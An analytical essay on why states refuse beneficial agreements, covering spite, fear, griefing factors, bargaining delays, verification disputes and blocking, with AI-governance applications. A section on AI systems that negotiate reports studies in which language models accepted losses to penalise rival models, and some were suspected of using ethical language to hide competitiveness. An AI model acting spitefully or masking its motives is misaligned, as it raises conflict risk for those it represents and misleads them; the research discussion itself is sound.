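In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if it sometimes wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. They think that people rarely want to harm everyone, but that hostility towards a particular group is more common and the wish to punish perceived wrongdoers is nearly universal.

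Macé and colleagues count vengefulness as a kind of spite. It helps to keep the two apart, because a rival may be able to end a wish for revenge by behaving better. Envy and fear also have conditions that would end them:

| Motive for holding a rival back | What would end it |
|---|---|
| Fear of what the rival will do with its gain | The rival cannot use the gain to do harm |
| Envy | The rival is no better off than the party itself |
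| Punishment of unfair treatment | The rival has treated the party fairly |
| Showing toughness | Nobody will find out, or the party expects no later dealings |
| Spite | None of these |

### The price of hurting a rival

How much spite it takes to refuse a deal depends on how much the refusal hurts the rival compared with the party refusing. In *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors*, George (2023) studies a measure of this called the griefing factor, which researchers use to assess sabotage on blockchains (shared digital ledgers). It is the harm an action does to the victim divided by the harm it does to the attacker. In George's example, Alice gets $1 and Bob gets $2 if both choose option A, and otherwise neither gets anything. If Alice switches to B, she loses $1 and costs Bob $2, so her griefing factor is 2.

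In the earlier example, a pause is worth 1 to the leader in AI and 3 to the follower, so a refusal by the leader has a griefing factor of 3. A party that subtracts r times its rival's gain from its own will refuse whenever the griefing factor is greater than 1/r, so the leader refuses when r is above 1/3. In the trust dilemma, a party that abandons mutual restraint loses 1 and makes its rival lose 4, so the cutoff for r is 1/4.

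George suggests designing systems with low griefing factors, so that only someone with a strong outside motive would find sabotage worthwhile. Negotiators could do this with the transfer described earlier, which leaves each side gaining 2 and so lowers the griefing factor of a refusal from 3 to 1. They don't need to know whether the leader is afraid or spiteful, because the transfer works in both cases.

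### Why one refusal can't reveal the motive

Other remedies do depend on the motive. Suppose two governments each have an r of 1/2. One fears that its rival would use any gain in a war, and the other enjoys seeing its rival fail. Both value the original deal at 1 − 3/2 = −0.5, so both refuse it, and both could truthfully say that the rival would gain too much.

Now suppose the rival's gain of 3 is something it cannot use against anyone, such as better forecasts of its own harvests. If Powell is right that the concern comes from the danger of attack, the frightened government's r drops to zero, so it values the deal at 1 and accepts. The spiteful government still values the deal at −0.5 and refuses, so a case where the rival's gain is harmless distinguishes spite from fear.

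This test is hard to run between states. A country that saves money on food can spend it on chips, so a frightened government may insist that no gain to a rival is harmless. A refusal that persists could also be a punishment or a show of toughness. Researchers can remove these motives one at a time in a laboratory, because the participants are strangers with no shared past who need never deal with each other again.

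### What people will pay to destroy

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) put 116 people, most of them students, into groups of four who couldn't see one another. Each player built up money over ten rounds of betting. The two players whose surnames came first in the alphabet received more to bet with and a large gift afterwards, so they had about £11 on average while the others had about £6. Each player then had one chance to pay to "burn" the others' money. Burning £1 cost between 2p and 25p, depending on the session, and nobody could profit from it. Even so, 62.5 per cent of players burned some money, and the average player lost 48.7 per cent of their earnings.

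In these sessions the griefing factor ranged from 50 down to 4, but price had little effect on who burned money. If each player had a fixed r, a higher price should have put many of them off, because a player would pay 2p if r was above 0.02 but 25p only if it was above 0.25. The amount burned began to fall noticeably only at 25p, a price that Zizzo and Oswald had expected to stop most of it. Subtracting r times the rival's gain therefore only roughly describes what these people did.

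Much of the burning also had a motive other than spite. Players burned the most money from the richest, and those who had received no gift cared whether the others had won their money by betting or been given it. Players who had received a gift seem to have expected attacks and retaliated in advance. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo ran a version in which only one randomly chosen player's decision took effect. A player whose decision counted would have lost nothing to the others, which should weaken the reason to retaliate in advance. Almost half of the players still burned money, destroying about 23 per cent of the others' earnings.

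Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, also tried to remove unfairness. They paid 40 students to evaluate magazine advertisements and kept them in the same anonymous pairs for eight or ten rounds. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's earnings, without paying or gaining any money by doing so. The partners could expect to earn the same amount, so there was no obvious inequality to correct.

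In the open version of the game, students could see what their partner had destroyed, and they chose to destroy something in 8.5 per cent of decisions. In the hidden version, the researchers also destroyed a random amount, so students usually couldn't tell how much of the damage their partner had done. They chose to destroy something in 39.4 per cent of those decisions. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that fear of retaliation, rather than kindness, had restrained students in the open version. Destruction rose sharply in the last round of both versions, when nobody could retaliate any more.

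These students come closer to spite than Zizzo and Oswald's players, but they paid nothing for the damage. When destruction is free, the griefing factor is infinite and any r above zero is enough to motivate it. Abbink and Sadrieh accept that some students may have attacked only because they expected their partner to attack.

Fewer people harm others when they have to pay to do so. In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024) let Slovak university students pay a small amount to reduce a stranger's reward. Only 4 per cent of those deciding alone did so. In a later experiment with adults, they added an option to help the other person, and participants generally destroyed less than in a similar experiment without it. Bauer and colleagues warn that games in which people can only do harm may exaggerate how many want to.

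### Rejected offers and the wish for fairness

People also give up money to deny it to someone else in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, reviewed experiments in several countries and found that most proposers offer between 40 and 50 per cent, very few offer less than 20 per cent, and responders often reject low offers. These findings held in Indonesia when the sum was worth three months' income. A responder who rejects an offer of 20 per cent gives up 20 per cent of the sum to deny the proposer 80 per cent, a griefing factor of 4.

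Fehr and Schmidt explain these rejections by a dislike of unequal outcomes. If x is a person's own payoff and y is the other person's, their utility is

U = x − α(y − x) when the other has more

U = x − β(x − y) when the other has less

where β is at least zero, less than 1 and no greater than α. A responder rejects any share below α / (1 + 2α), so someone with an α of 1/3 rejects less than 20 per cent. Someone who is behind and has an α of 4 would give up $1 to cost the other person $1.25.

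The first line is Grieco's formula with α in place of k. A person who wants fairness and a state that fears its rival will therefore refuse the same deals when they would come out behind, but they behave differently when they are ahead. Suppose a party has 3, its rival has 1, and the party can pay 0.5 to destroy everything the rival has. Someone who dislikes inequality never pays, because paying would cost them money and widen the gap. A party with an r above 1/2 does pay, whether from spite or fear. How a party treats a weaker rival can therefore rule out fairness as its motive, but the harmless-gain test is still needed to tell spite from fear.

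Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people enjoy being ahead and so have a negative β. They left such people out of the model because they would have almost no effect on the outcomes of the experiments it was meant to explain.

Fehr and Schmidt also show that a dislike of inequality matters only when someone can act on it. In another experiment, several responders competed for one proposer's offer. By the last round, 71 per cent of them were willing to accept an offer of nothing. A responder who refused would not have stopped the proposer from keeping most of the money, because someone else would have accepted. Similarly, a spiteful government does its rival little harm by refusing an agreement if the rival can sign a similar one with other countries. Spite is a more plausible reason for refusing a deal between two powers, where one refusal denies the rival all the gains from the deal.

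### Whether states and companies behave like individuals

A head of government personally bears only part of the country's loss from refusing verification. Suppose a refusal makes the country lose 1 and its rival lose 3, and the leader bears a tenth of the country's loss. The griefing factor (the rival's loss divided by one's own) is then 30 for the leader instead of 3, so even a slight dislike of the rival (an r above 1/30) is enough to make the leader prefer refusing. The leader's own loss is larger if voters would blame the leader for the lost agreement. But some voters may also want the rival to lose, and a voter gives up even less than a leader by acting on that hostility, because a single vote almost never decides whether the country signs.

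Bauer and colleagues tested how sharing a decision affects people's willingness to do harm. They put some of the Slovak students into groups of three, where each member chose privately and a random draw decided whose choice would count. Nobody learned whose choice was drawn. In these groups, 13 per cent chose to pay to harm a stranger, compared with 4 per cent of students deciding alone. The figure was 7 per cent when group members could see each other's choices, and 2 per cent when they had to talk and reach a joint decision. In a representative sample of 4,243 Slovak adults, they found the same rise when people chose privately in a group.

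An election resembles the groups that chose in secret, while a cabinet or negotiating team is more like the groups that had to agree. Officials will find it hard to justify to colleagues giving up a benefit to the country just to hurt a rival, which is some reason to think that institutions filter out spite. But the groups in Bauer and colleagues' study were made up of strangers with small sums at stake and no common enemy. Officials who have spent their careers opposing the same rival might instead encourage each other's hostility. In the same study, groups that decided jointly also cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma than individuals did, so a ministry might filter out spite and still refuse verification out of self-interest.

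National status is a separate motive from spite. A country that wants to be first in AI loses something it values when a rival catches up, even if the rival is no threat. Unlike a spiteful country, it gets the rank it wants in return for what it gives up. But it would also refuse verification when the rival's gain could do no harm. Compensation is difficult because two countries can't both be first, although a joint project might let them share the credit. Macé and colleagues also distinguish these concerns from spite, and note that people may accept large material losses to protect their honour or status.

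Companies probably have less room for spite than governments do, because investors can often replace managers who lose money pursuing a grudge. A company that spends money to weaken a competitor usually expects to win customers later, so the spending is an investment rather than spite. A founder who controls the board is more like a head of government, and could spend shareholders' money on a personal grudge.

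These findings make it plausible that hostility tips some close decisions towards refusal. They are much weaker evidence that a government would give up a large benefit out of spite alone.

### Strategy that looks like spite, and the reverse

In *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, Sobel (2005) imagines an executive, Paul, who loses his job after more than ten years. He destroys the company's vital documents and sabotages its computer files for six months. Paul may resent the wealth of his former boss, Marsha, or want to retaliate for an insult. But he may also be showing future employers that nobody can push him around, or carrying out a threat meant to stop Marsha from firing him.

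Sobel notes that these explanations predict different behaviour. If Paul wants a reputation, he needs people to know what he did, and he has less to gain the closer he is to retirement. If he is repaying an insult, he should do less damage when Marsha had no choice or had treated him generously. If he dislikes her being rich, he should do less damage when she has lost money as well.

A government's refusal can also look pointless when the government expects to gain from it later, perhaps by weakening the rival before a conflict or getting a better offer. George makes a similar point about blockchains, where an attacker who seems to be wasting money may have a reward outside the system. Anyone who finds a refusal that looks purely spiteful should therefore check whether the payoffs omit a gain of this kind.

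Even sincere hostility can benefit the party that feels it. Macé and colleagues suggest that others may give way to a party they believe would accept heavy losses in a conflict. Evolution or training could therefore favour a genuine desire to harm opponents, even though the party isn't thinking about this advantage.

Some evidence also suggests that people use strategic reasons as cover for hostility. A 2019 review of research on revenge, cited by Macé and colleagues, found that people often explain revenge as deterrence but don't seem to choose it for that reason. They match the punishment to the offence more than to the punishment's effect on future behaviour, and they take revenge on people they know they won't meet again. Abbink and Sadrieh's students were over four times as likely to destroy money when the loss could be blamed on chance. A government that rejects AI inspections has better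 cover than those students did, because exposed secrets and breakout are real dangers that it can cite whatever its motive.

Sobel warns that people can usually construct a story to fit their preferred explanation after the event. Strategic explanations are worth trying first because they suggest offers that might change a government's mind. Spite becomes a more likely explanation if the government rejects a good remedy for each objection and then raises a new one.

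### Spite in AI systems that advise or negotiate

Governments and companies may come to rely on AI systems to assess offers or negotiate for them, and these systems might have spiteful preferences. Macé and colleagues worry that such preferences would make conflict more likely. Suppose a conflict would leave each side 2 worse off than a settlement. A system with an r of 1/2 subtracts half of its rival's loss from its own, so it counts the conflict as a loss of only 1. It will therefore accept a greater risk of conflict to get a better deal.

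Macé and colleagues describe several ways in which training could produce spite:

- If developers keep whichever system scores highest among several competitors, a system can win by lowering the others' scores.
- Spite can make a system's threats believable, so opponents give way and its scores improve.
- A system that learns from people may copy their pointless retaliation.
- A system may learn to punish bad behaviour in training and then do so in situations where punishment serves no purpose.

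Developers could try to make AI systems less spiteful by scoring them on their absolute performance, replacing some zero-sum games in training, and filtering out examples of human spite. These measures might not work if developers had already failed to give a system the goals they intended. A less spiteful system might also receive worse offers from competitors that no longer feared it, although this effect is probably small. Developers would need tests that can tell spite from justified punishment, since they would still want a system to respond to cheating.

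In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models for something like envy. Each model chose among four options that gave points to itself and to another model. It could change its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after seeing what the other had supposedly chosen. Llama-4-Maverick sometimes accepted losses to impose large penalties on the other model. In one conversation, Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to reduce its opponent's score after an aggressive move.

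The results are hard to interpret. In one set of options, a model could take 5 points and give the other player 7, or take 4 and give the other player 2. A model that chose the second option gave up 1 point to deprive the other player of 5, a griefing factor of 5. Claude-3.7-Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-Small all chose it consistently. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe Mistral-Small as cooperative but suspect that the other two used ethical language to hide competitiveness. Because all three made the same choice, these labels depend heavily on how the models explained themselves.

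The instructions may also have encouraged rivalry. They presented the game as an evaluation out of 100 points and told each model whether it was ahead or behind, so a model that protected its lead may simply have treated winning as its task. The models tested are also well behind the best available in late 2026, and Ramamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that competitive behaviour may change as developers update the models.

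*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) includes a test of punishment in which a model gives a partner 50 points and learns that the partner gave nothing back. The model can then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. A model that does so may be punishing selfishness rather than acting out of spite. Researchers could check for spite by offering the same choice after a partner has been generous, with no talk of winning and no later rounds.

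## Reputation, holding out for better terms, and domestic opponents

A government may turn down a good offer because it expects a better one, worries about how accepting would look, or lacks the votes at home to accept. In all three cases, it could still want an agreement and have little fear of its rival's gains.

### Agreeing on which deal to sign

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that almost every attempt at cooperation has two stages. The parties first have to agree on one of the many deals that they would all prefer to no deal, and then they have to enforce it. The prisoner's dilemma describes the enforcement stage but leaves out the bargaining stage, in which both sides want an agreement but disagree about its terms.

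In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals. State 1 prefers the first and state 2 prefers the second. Until one of them gives in, there is no agreement, and both are worse off than under either deal. In one example, a state gets 1 a year from the deal it prefers, 0 from the other deal and −5 from no deal, and it values what it gets next year 10 per cent less than what it gets this year.

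Winning the argument is then worth 1 a year indefinitely, or about 10 today. A state that holds out for a year loses 5, because even the worse deal would end the standoff. A state is indifferent between holding out and giving in when its rival gives in at a rate of 5/10, or 0.5 a year. If both states give in at that rate, the standoff lasts a year on average and has a 63 per cent chance of ending within the first year. This is the slowest outcome the model allows. In others, one side may give in at the start.

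Now suppose the states care more about the future and discount it by only 5 per cent a year. Winning is worth 20, but a year's delay still costs 5. The average standoff lasts two years, and the chance of agreement within the first year falls to 39 per cent. In general, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (ρ × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x and y are what the two deals are worth to state 1 each year, c₁ and c₂ are the yearly costs of having no agreement, and ρ is the discount rate.

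How long the deal will last has a similar effect. If the gains from cooperation will disappear in two years, winning is worth at most 2, and it makes little sense to lose 5 a year for the chance to win. Governments might therefore agree on a short AI pause more quickly than on a permanent treaty, even if they want the treaty more. Verification can also make bargaining harder, because a government that expects an agreement to hold has more reason to fight over its terms. If inspectors were so slow that only one of the two deals could hold, the states would have no choice between deals to fight over.

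Real negotiators usually have more than two options and can split the difference. In the simplest models with many possible deals, they agree at once. They may still delay when neither side knows how badly the other needs a deal, because each can hold out to show that its own need is not urgent. In Fearon's example with two possible deals, each state loses between 1 and 2 a year without an agreement, and only that state knows its exact loss. At a 10 per cent discount rate, a state that loses 2 a year gives in immediately, one that loses 1.5 waits about 4 years, and one that loses 1.1 waits about 17.

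Fearon thinks this explains part of the early Cold War. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power "which should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles saw the arms race as costly but expected the Soviet Union to back down first. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concludes instead that most American officials preferred the race to any agreement they could imagine reaching. One memo can't settle this disagreement, but it shows a senior official reasoning as the model predicts.

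Both sides would have strong reason to hold out for better terms in an AI agreement that might decide who controls superintelligence. But each would keep developing AI while they argued, and the risk of an accident or a decisive breakthrough makes waiting more dangerous. Their bargaining positions could also change, which Fearon's model leaves out. If the leader expects its lead to grow and the follower expects to catch up, both will think waiting improves their terms, and at least one of them will be wrong.

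Holding out is easy to confuse with concern about relative gains, since both lead a government to complain about its share. Fearon points out that a government holding out just wants more for itself and doesn't fear what its rival will do with a larger share. It should sign once its rival concedes enough or a real deadline arrives. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American delegation's authority to negotiate expired.

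### What accepting or refusing tells others

A government may also refuse one deal to look tough and get better terms in later ones. Suppose the deal is worth g, and refusing it would improve the government's terms in each of n later negotiations. Refusing is the better choice if the average improvement is greater than g/n. In the earlier examples, mutual restraint was worth 2 more than racing, so a government that expects four more negotiations would need an average improvement of more than 0.5. If it thinks refusing has only an even chance of improving those terms, the improvement would have to average more than 1.

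Looking too keen to cooperate can give a rival leverage. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that the rival may demand concessions in other disputes. For example, a Russian official who wanted to revive nuclear arms control would have to overcome colleagues who would rather save it as a bargaining chip for talks on Ukraine. The more American officials stress the importance of a crisis hotline with China, the more China can show resolve by not answering it. Weisiger suggests that other countries or international organisations could propose talks so that neither rival has to ask first, though he expects this to help only somewhat.

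Accepting verification can also set a precedent. A government that has let inspectors into one data centre will find it harder to explain why they can't see the next.

But refusing can also hurt a government, because others may take it as a sign of guilt, as American officials did with Iraq. If the government loses k this way, the average improvement it needs rises to (g + k)/n. In the earlier trust dilemma, each side would hold back only if it was more than two-thirds sure that the other would too. If a refusal lowers the rival's confidence from 75 to 60 per cent, the rival starts racing, and the government may lose far more than it could win back in later talks.

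Scholars disagree about whether countries develop reputations for resolve. Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a country's reputation for standing firm is one of the few things worth fighting over. Jonathan Mercer replied in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that leaders tend to attribute a rival's retreat to circumstances rather than character, so backing down rarely earns a reputation for weakness. Daryl Press found in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in several crises judged an opponent's threats by its current power and interests, not its past conduct. However, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo reported in 2015 that countries that had backed down were more likely to face later military challenges.

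These studies are about threats and crises, so they are weak evidence about what a rival infers when a government agrees to inspections. A government may also overestimate how many later negotiations there will be in which a reputation for toughness could help it. If it really believes that the AI race will soon produce a permanent winner, it should expect few.

### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963, the Soviet Union and the United States had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests for six years. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but couldn't always tell them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two governments also disagreed about how inspectors would work and about the treaty's wording. They never got a full ban, and the treaty they signed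 later that year left out underground tests.

The two governments had long disagreed about inspection. In the summary of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the Americans thought promises to disarm were empty without controls, while the Soviets thought inspection without disarmament was espionage. When the American envoy Averell Harriman promised that inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev answered that you can't stop a mouse from going for the cheese.

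Daley notes that neither figure, three nor seven visits, came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, but technical facts affect how much uncertainty each number leaves. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 50 unexplained tremors a year, 5 of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits have a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 55 per cent chance. If better seismometers cut the unexplained tremors to 20, still including the 5 tests, three visits have a 60 per cent chance.

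Seismologists can help estimate the number of tremors, but they can't judge whether 28 per cent is enough, because that depends on how tempting cheating is and how much harm a few secret tests would do. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a one-in-three chance of being caught in time was enough to deter a cheat, so seven visits would have been enough and three would have fallen just short. A government that wanted to be 90 per cent sure of catching a violation would have rejected both.

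The main lesson Daley takes from Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification*, a history of the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton, is that political actors decide what counts as "adequate" verification. Technical evidence only limits what anyone can reasonably claim.

### How opponents raise the standard of proof

No technical fact settles how much verification is enough, so opponents of a treaty can keep demanding more. Opponents of the nuclear test ban argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This could work, but how well depended on the rock, the digging and whether anyone noticed other signs of the test. Opponents assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of evasion as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed how hard the method would be and what a cheat would lose if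 caught.

*The politics of verification* (1993), an article on later test-ban talks that shares its title with Gallagher's book, is harsher. It accuses opponents of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring and then calling them a fatal flaw. It concludes that the feasibility of verification was not the main obstacle to further limits.

A government can also change the standard after it has signed. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes how the Reagan administration replaced the 1970s requirement of "adequate" verification with a stricter one, "effective" verification, which emphasised on-site inspection. Two treaties negotiated by earlier presidents, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 and the SALT II missile agreement of 1979, did not meet the new standard. Yet doubts about verification were delaying improvements to it, because important verification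 provisions in the 1974 treaty could not take effect while the two treaties awaited the Senate's approval, as SIPRI pointed out at the time.

Daley expects the same contest over any limit on AI training. Negotiators would have to settle how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find, how likely they must be to find it, how quickly, and how to add up a run split between several sites. Some objections would expose real defects, but others would be attempts to kill the agreement, presented as engineering requirements. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, warn that domestic pressure for more transparency than compliance requires can undermine a whole deal.

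Daley proposes testing verification methods before positions harden, using agreed assumptions about how a cheater would behave, disclosed funding and independent replication. An international group of scientists did something similar for nuclear tests, spending two decades working on methods that went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Their work helped produce the treaty, but it didn't persuade enough American senators. The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999 (Bower 2008).

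### The case against arms control

Some opponents object to more than the quality of the inspections. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) argues that arms control has repeatedly put the United States at a disadvantage over the past century. In her account, Washington obeys the letter and the "spirit" of its treaties, while hostile governments ignore them when they become inconvenient and use them to restrain the American programmes they fear most. American officials, she says, then avoid confronting violations to protect the negotiations.

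Dodge's examples include the 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defence, after which the Soviet Union greatly increased its number of warheads. After the Cold War, the United States stopped nuclear testing and delayed modernising its arsenal, yet China began a large build-up. Dodge also attributes the failures to wishful thinking, such as the belief that negotiating will by itself improve relations or that a rival will copy American restraint. She recommends a "red team", a group of officials who would look for such mistakes in American negotiating positions.

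Even Egel and Vaynman, who favour arms control, accept that the Soviet Union broke SALT II by developing a new missile and encrypting test data, and broke the 1972 missile-defence treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk. But both agreements survived, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles before settling these complaints. Egel and Vaynman add that an agreement can still be useful when some parties violate it. For example, observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty gave the United States information about Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014, despite years of concern about Russia's compliance.

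Whether an agreement left the United States worse off depends on what the rival would have built without it, so evidence that the rival cheated or kept arming isn't enough to show that it did. The growth in Soviet warheads also partly reflects weak verification. The Heritage Foundation explains that counting warheads as well as launchers would have required the inspections that Moscow refused. This is more a reason to ask for better checks than to refuse them.

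Dodge's claim that governments use agreements to gain an advantage is better supported, though hostile governments aren't the only ones that do this. *The Purposes of Arms Control* lists advantage as one of three historical aims of arms control, along with disarmament and stability, and cites the naval limits that Britain and the United States imposed on Japan as an example of seeking advantage. Leaders who share Dodge's view will suspect that a rival's AI proposal is aimed at whatever they do best, and inspections can't remove that suspicion.

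### Why hawks find it easier to sign

A president who wants a treaty has to persuade people who know less about the rival than the president does. In the United States, a formal treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) models why hawks, who put more weight on outdoing foreign rivals, have an advantage in getting treaties ratified over doves, who would rather spend money at home.

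If a country spends a share m of its resources on its military and its rival spends M, the value of this to a politician is

(1 − m) + w × m / (m + M)

The first part is what remains for other uses. The second is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing for, multiplied by a weight w that is higher for hawks. In a hypothetical case, both countries spend 0.25 and a treaty would cut both to 0.15. The hawk has a w of 1 and the dove has a w of 0.64.

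| | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| Dove | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.09 |

A hawkish leader signs a treaty only if the rival will comply. A dovish leader gains even if the rival cheats, because the treaty helps justify cuts the leader wanted anyway. Senators can therefore infer that a deal is probably safe if a hawk signs it, but they learn very little from a dove's signature.

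A dovish president can still get a treaty ratified by offering what Kreps and colleagues call a ratification premium. This is a concession, usually more military spending outside the treaty, to a hawkish senator who knows the issue well. If that senator is hawkish enough, other senators can trust the endorsement even when they know about the concession, because the senator wouldn't have endorsed a dangerous treaty to get it.

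The record of four presidents fits this theory well. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush, both Republicans, easily won approval for arms treaties. Barack Obama won approval for New START by agreeing to a major modernisation of nuclear weapons. Jimmy Carter came close to a similar bargain over SALT II, but a series of crises changed American views of the Soviet Union, and the concessions he needed to make became too great. Four treaties can't prove the theory, and the model can't distinguish a principled hawk from a senator who wants to deny the other party a success. If the same logic holds for AI, a dovish president might have to promise more military AI to get an inspection treaty approved, which would give the rival a new reason to hesitate.

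Hawks have this advantage only when leaders must convince voters or legislators who are less well informed. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that doves are better placed in autocracies, because voters can't remove them for trusting a rival and the officials who might remove them usually know the facts already. He examines the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel, in which hawks who faced elections (Ronald Reagan and Menachem Begin) made peace with doves who did not (Mikhail Gorbachev and Anwar Sadat). A foreign government may therefore prefer to wait for a hawk in Washington who can get a treaty approved, though that hawk may not want one.

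### When political upheaval helps

In her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that arms control agreements become more likely when political change at home makes a state less predictable to others, even though its rivals can't be sure who will be in power next year. She has catalogued about 225 such agreements since 1713.

Suppose a deal without checks is worth 2 with an honest rival and −2 with a cheat. Thorough checks subtract 0.5 from its value either way but limit the harm a cheat can do, so the deal is then worth 1.5 with an honest rival and −1 with a cheat.

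| Chance that the rival is honest | Value without checks | Value with thorough checks | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.6 | −0.75 | No agreement |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | Agreement with thorough checks |
| 90% | 1.6 | 1.25 | Restraint without checks |

A government that is nearly sure its rival would cheat doesn't bother to negotiate. Upheaval in the rival country can raise the government's estimate of the chance that the rival would comply from 10 to 50 per cent, which makes a closely monitored deal worth trying. Vaynman calls this "risking". Upheaval in a friendly country can lower the same estimate from 90 per cent, so a government that had relied on informal restraint asks for a written agreement and some exchange of information, which she calls "hedging".

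Vaynman's main example is the 1987 missile treaty. That September, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued about how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Neither side was sure of the other, and Vaynman thinks those doubts probably made the treaty possible.

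Fearon's model suggests that upheaval could also help because a leader who may soon lose power has less reason to hold out for terms whose benefits would come over decades. But such a leader is harder to trust to keep a long agreement, and Carter's experience shows that a crisis can destroy a deal that was nearly done.

Coe and Vaynman argue instead that domestic opposition is strong only because safe inspection is hard. If checks could prove compliance without exposing secrets, opponents would have few arguments left. The 1963 treaty fits this account, since it banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each side could detect without inspectors, while the attempt to ban underground tests failed.

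The reply works less well for the treaties that Kreps and colleagues compare. Obama had to offer concessions to win support that Bush did not need, and a change in how Americans saw the Soviet Union finally left Carter unable to get his treaty ratified. Safer inspections would have removed one of his opponents' arguments, but he would still have needed the votes of senators who distrusted Moscow.

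## Blocking: how one refusal stops an agreement among others

Many international negotiations work by consensus, which means that a proposal fails if any government objects. A government that refuses under this rule blocks the agreement for everyone else too. In the American Senate, by comparison, opponents of a treaty need a third of the votes to stop it.

One party's refusal can block an agreement even if no voting rule gives it a veto. The refuser may control something the agreement can't work without, such as a part that every new AI chip needs, or the others may gain nothing from restraint unless the refuser also holds back. If the others can go ahead without the refuser and still benefit, it has stayed out of the agreement but hasn't blocked it.

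### Who is pivotal

Suppose, using invented figures, that five parties hold all the world's frontier compute, and a limit on training is worth having only if parties with at least 80 per cent of that compute join.

| Party | Share of compute | Share left if only this party refuses | Can it block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | Yes |
| B | 25% | 75% | Yes |
| C | 15% | 85% | No |
| D | 12% | 88% | No |
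| E | 8% | 92% | No |

Any party with more than 20 per cent can block the agreement alone, because the agreement needs at least 80 per cent to work. A party is pivotal if the limit works with it and fails without it, which depends on who else has joined. If C stays out, the other four hold 85 per cent. D and E then also become pivotal, because losing either would leave less than 80 per cent.

If the parties joined one at a time in random order, A and B would each carry the total past the threshold 38 per cent of the time, C 13 per cent, and D and E 5 per cent each. A has more compute than B but no more power to block an agreement.

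Now suppose a working limit is worth 2 to every party, including those outside it, and each member gives up 1 to comply. C gets 1 by joining but 2 if it stays out while the others comply, so it has a reason not to join. A can't benefit from staying out, because there is no limit without it, so it loses 1 by refusing. But the other four also lose 1 each if A refuses, so A can demand up to 4 from them in return for joining. B can make the same demand, and the two may hold out against each other as in Fearon's model.

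A lower threshold would make it harder for one party to block an agreement. Any party could do so alone if the threshold were 95 per cent, but none could if it were 60. Negotiators can't set the threshold freely, though, because it depends on how much a party outside the agreement could do with its compute.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but contained no formal way to verify the ban. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations of biological facilities, visits to some of them and investigations of suspected violations. The chairman, Tibor Toth, proposed a compromise text in March 2001. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part supported it as the basis for a final decision. On 25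 July the United States rejected the text and said that no changes could save it. The negotiations then collapsed, as Whitehair and Brugger describe in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave his reasons in a speech published as USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of facilities that could be relevant, and the list kept changing. States would declare an almost random selection of their facilities, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those. If a country had 10,000 such facilities, declared 500 and received 50 visits a year, a weapons laboratory as likely as any other facility to be declared would have a 1 in 200 chance of a visit each year.

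Mahley also thought the visits could expose companies' production methods and secrets of the American biodefence programme, the largest that any participant had described. He said that even the most intrusive visits physically possible would not produce reliable information. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, he was claiming that inspections would become too dangerous long before they became useful.

This is a serious objection, but the draft's investigations didn't depend on a lottery. A state could ask for an investigation when it suspected a violation. James Leonard, a former American ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, disagreed with Mahley at a congressional hearing two weeks before the refusal. USINFO (2001) reported that Leonard thought the protocol was imperfect but would still make the United States safer. Mahley's other reasons included the difficulty of getting the text through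 the Senate and some countries' demands for an end to export controls.

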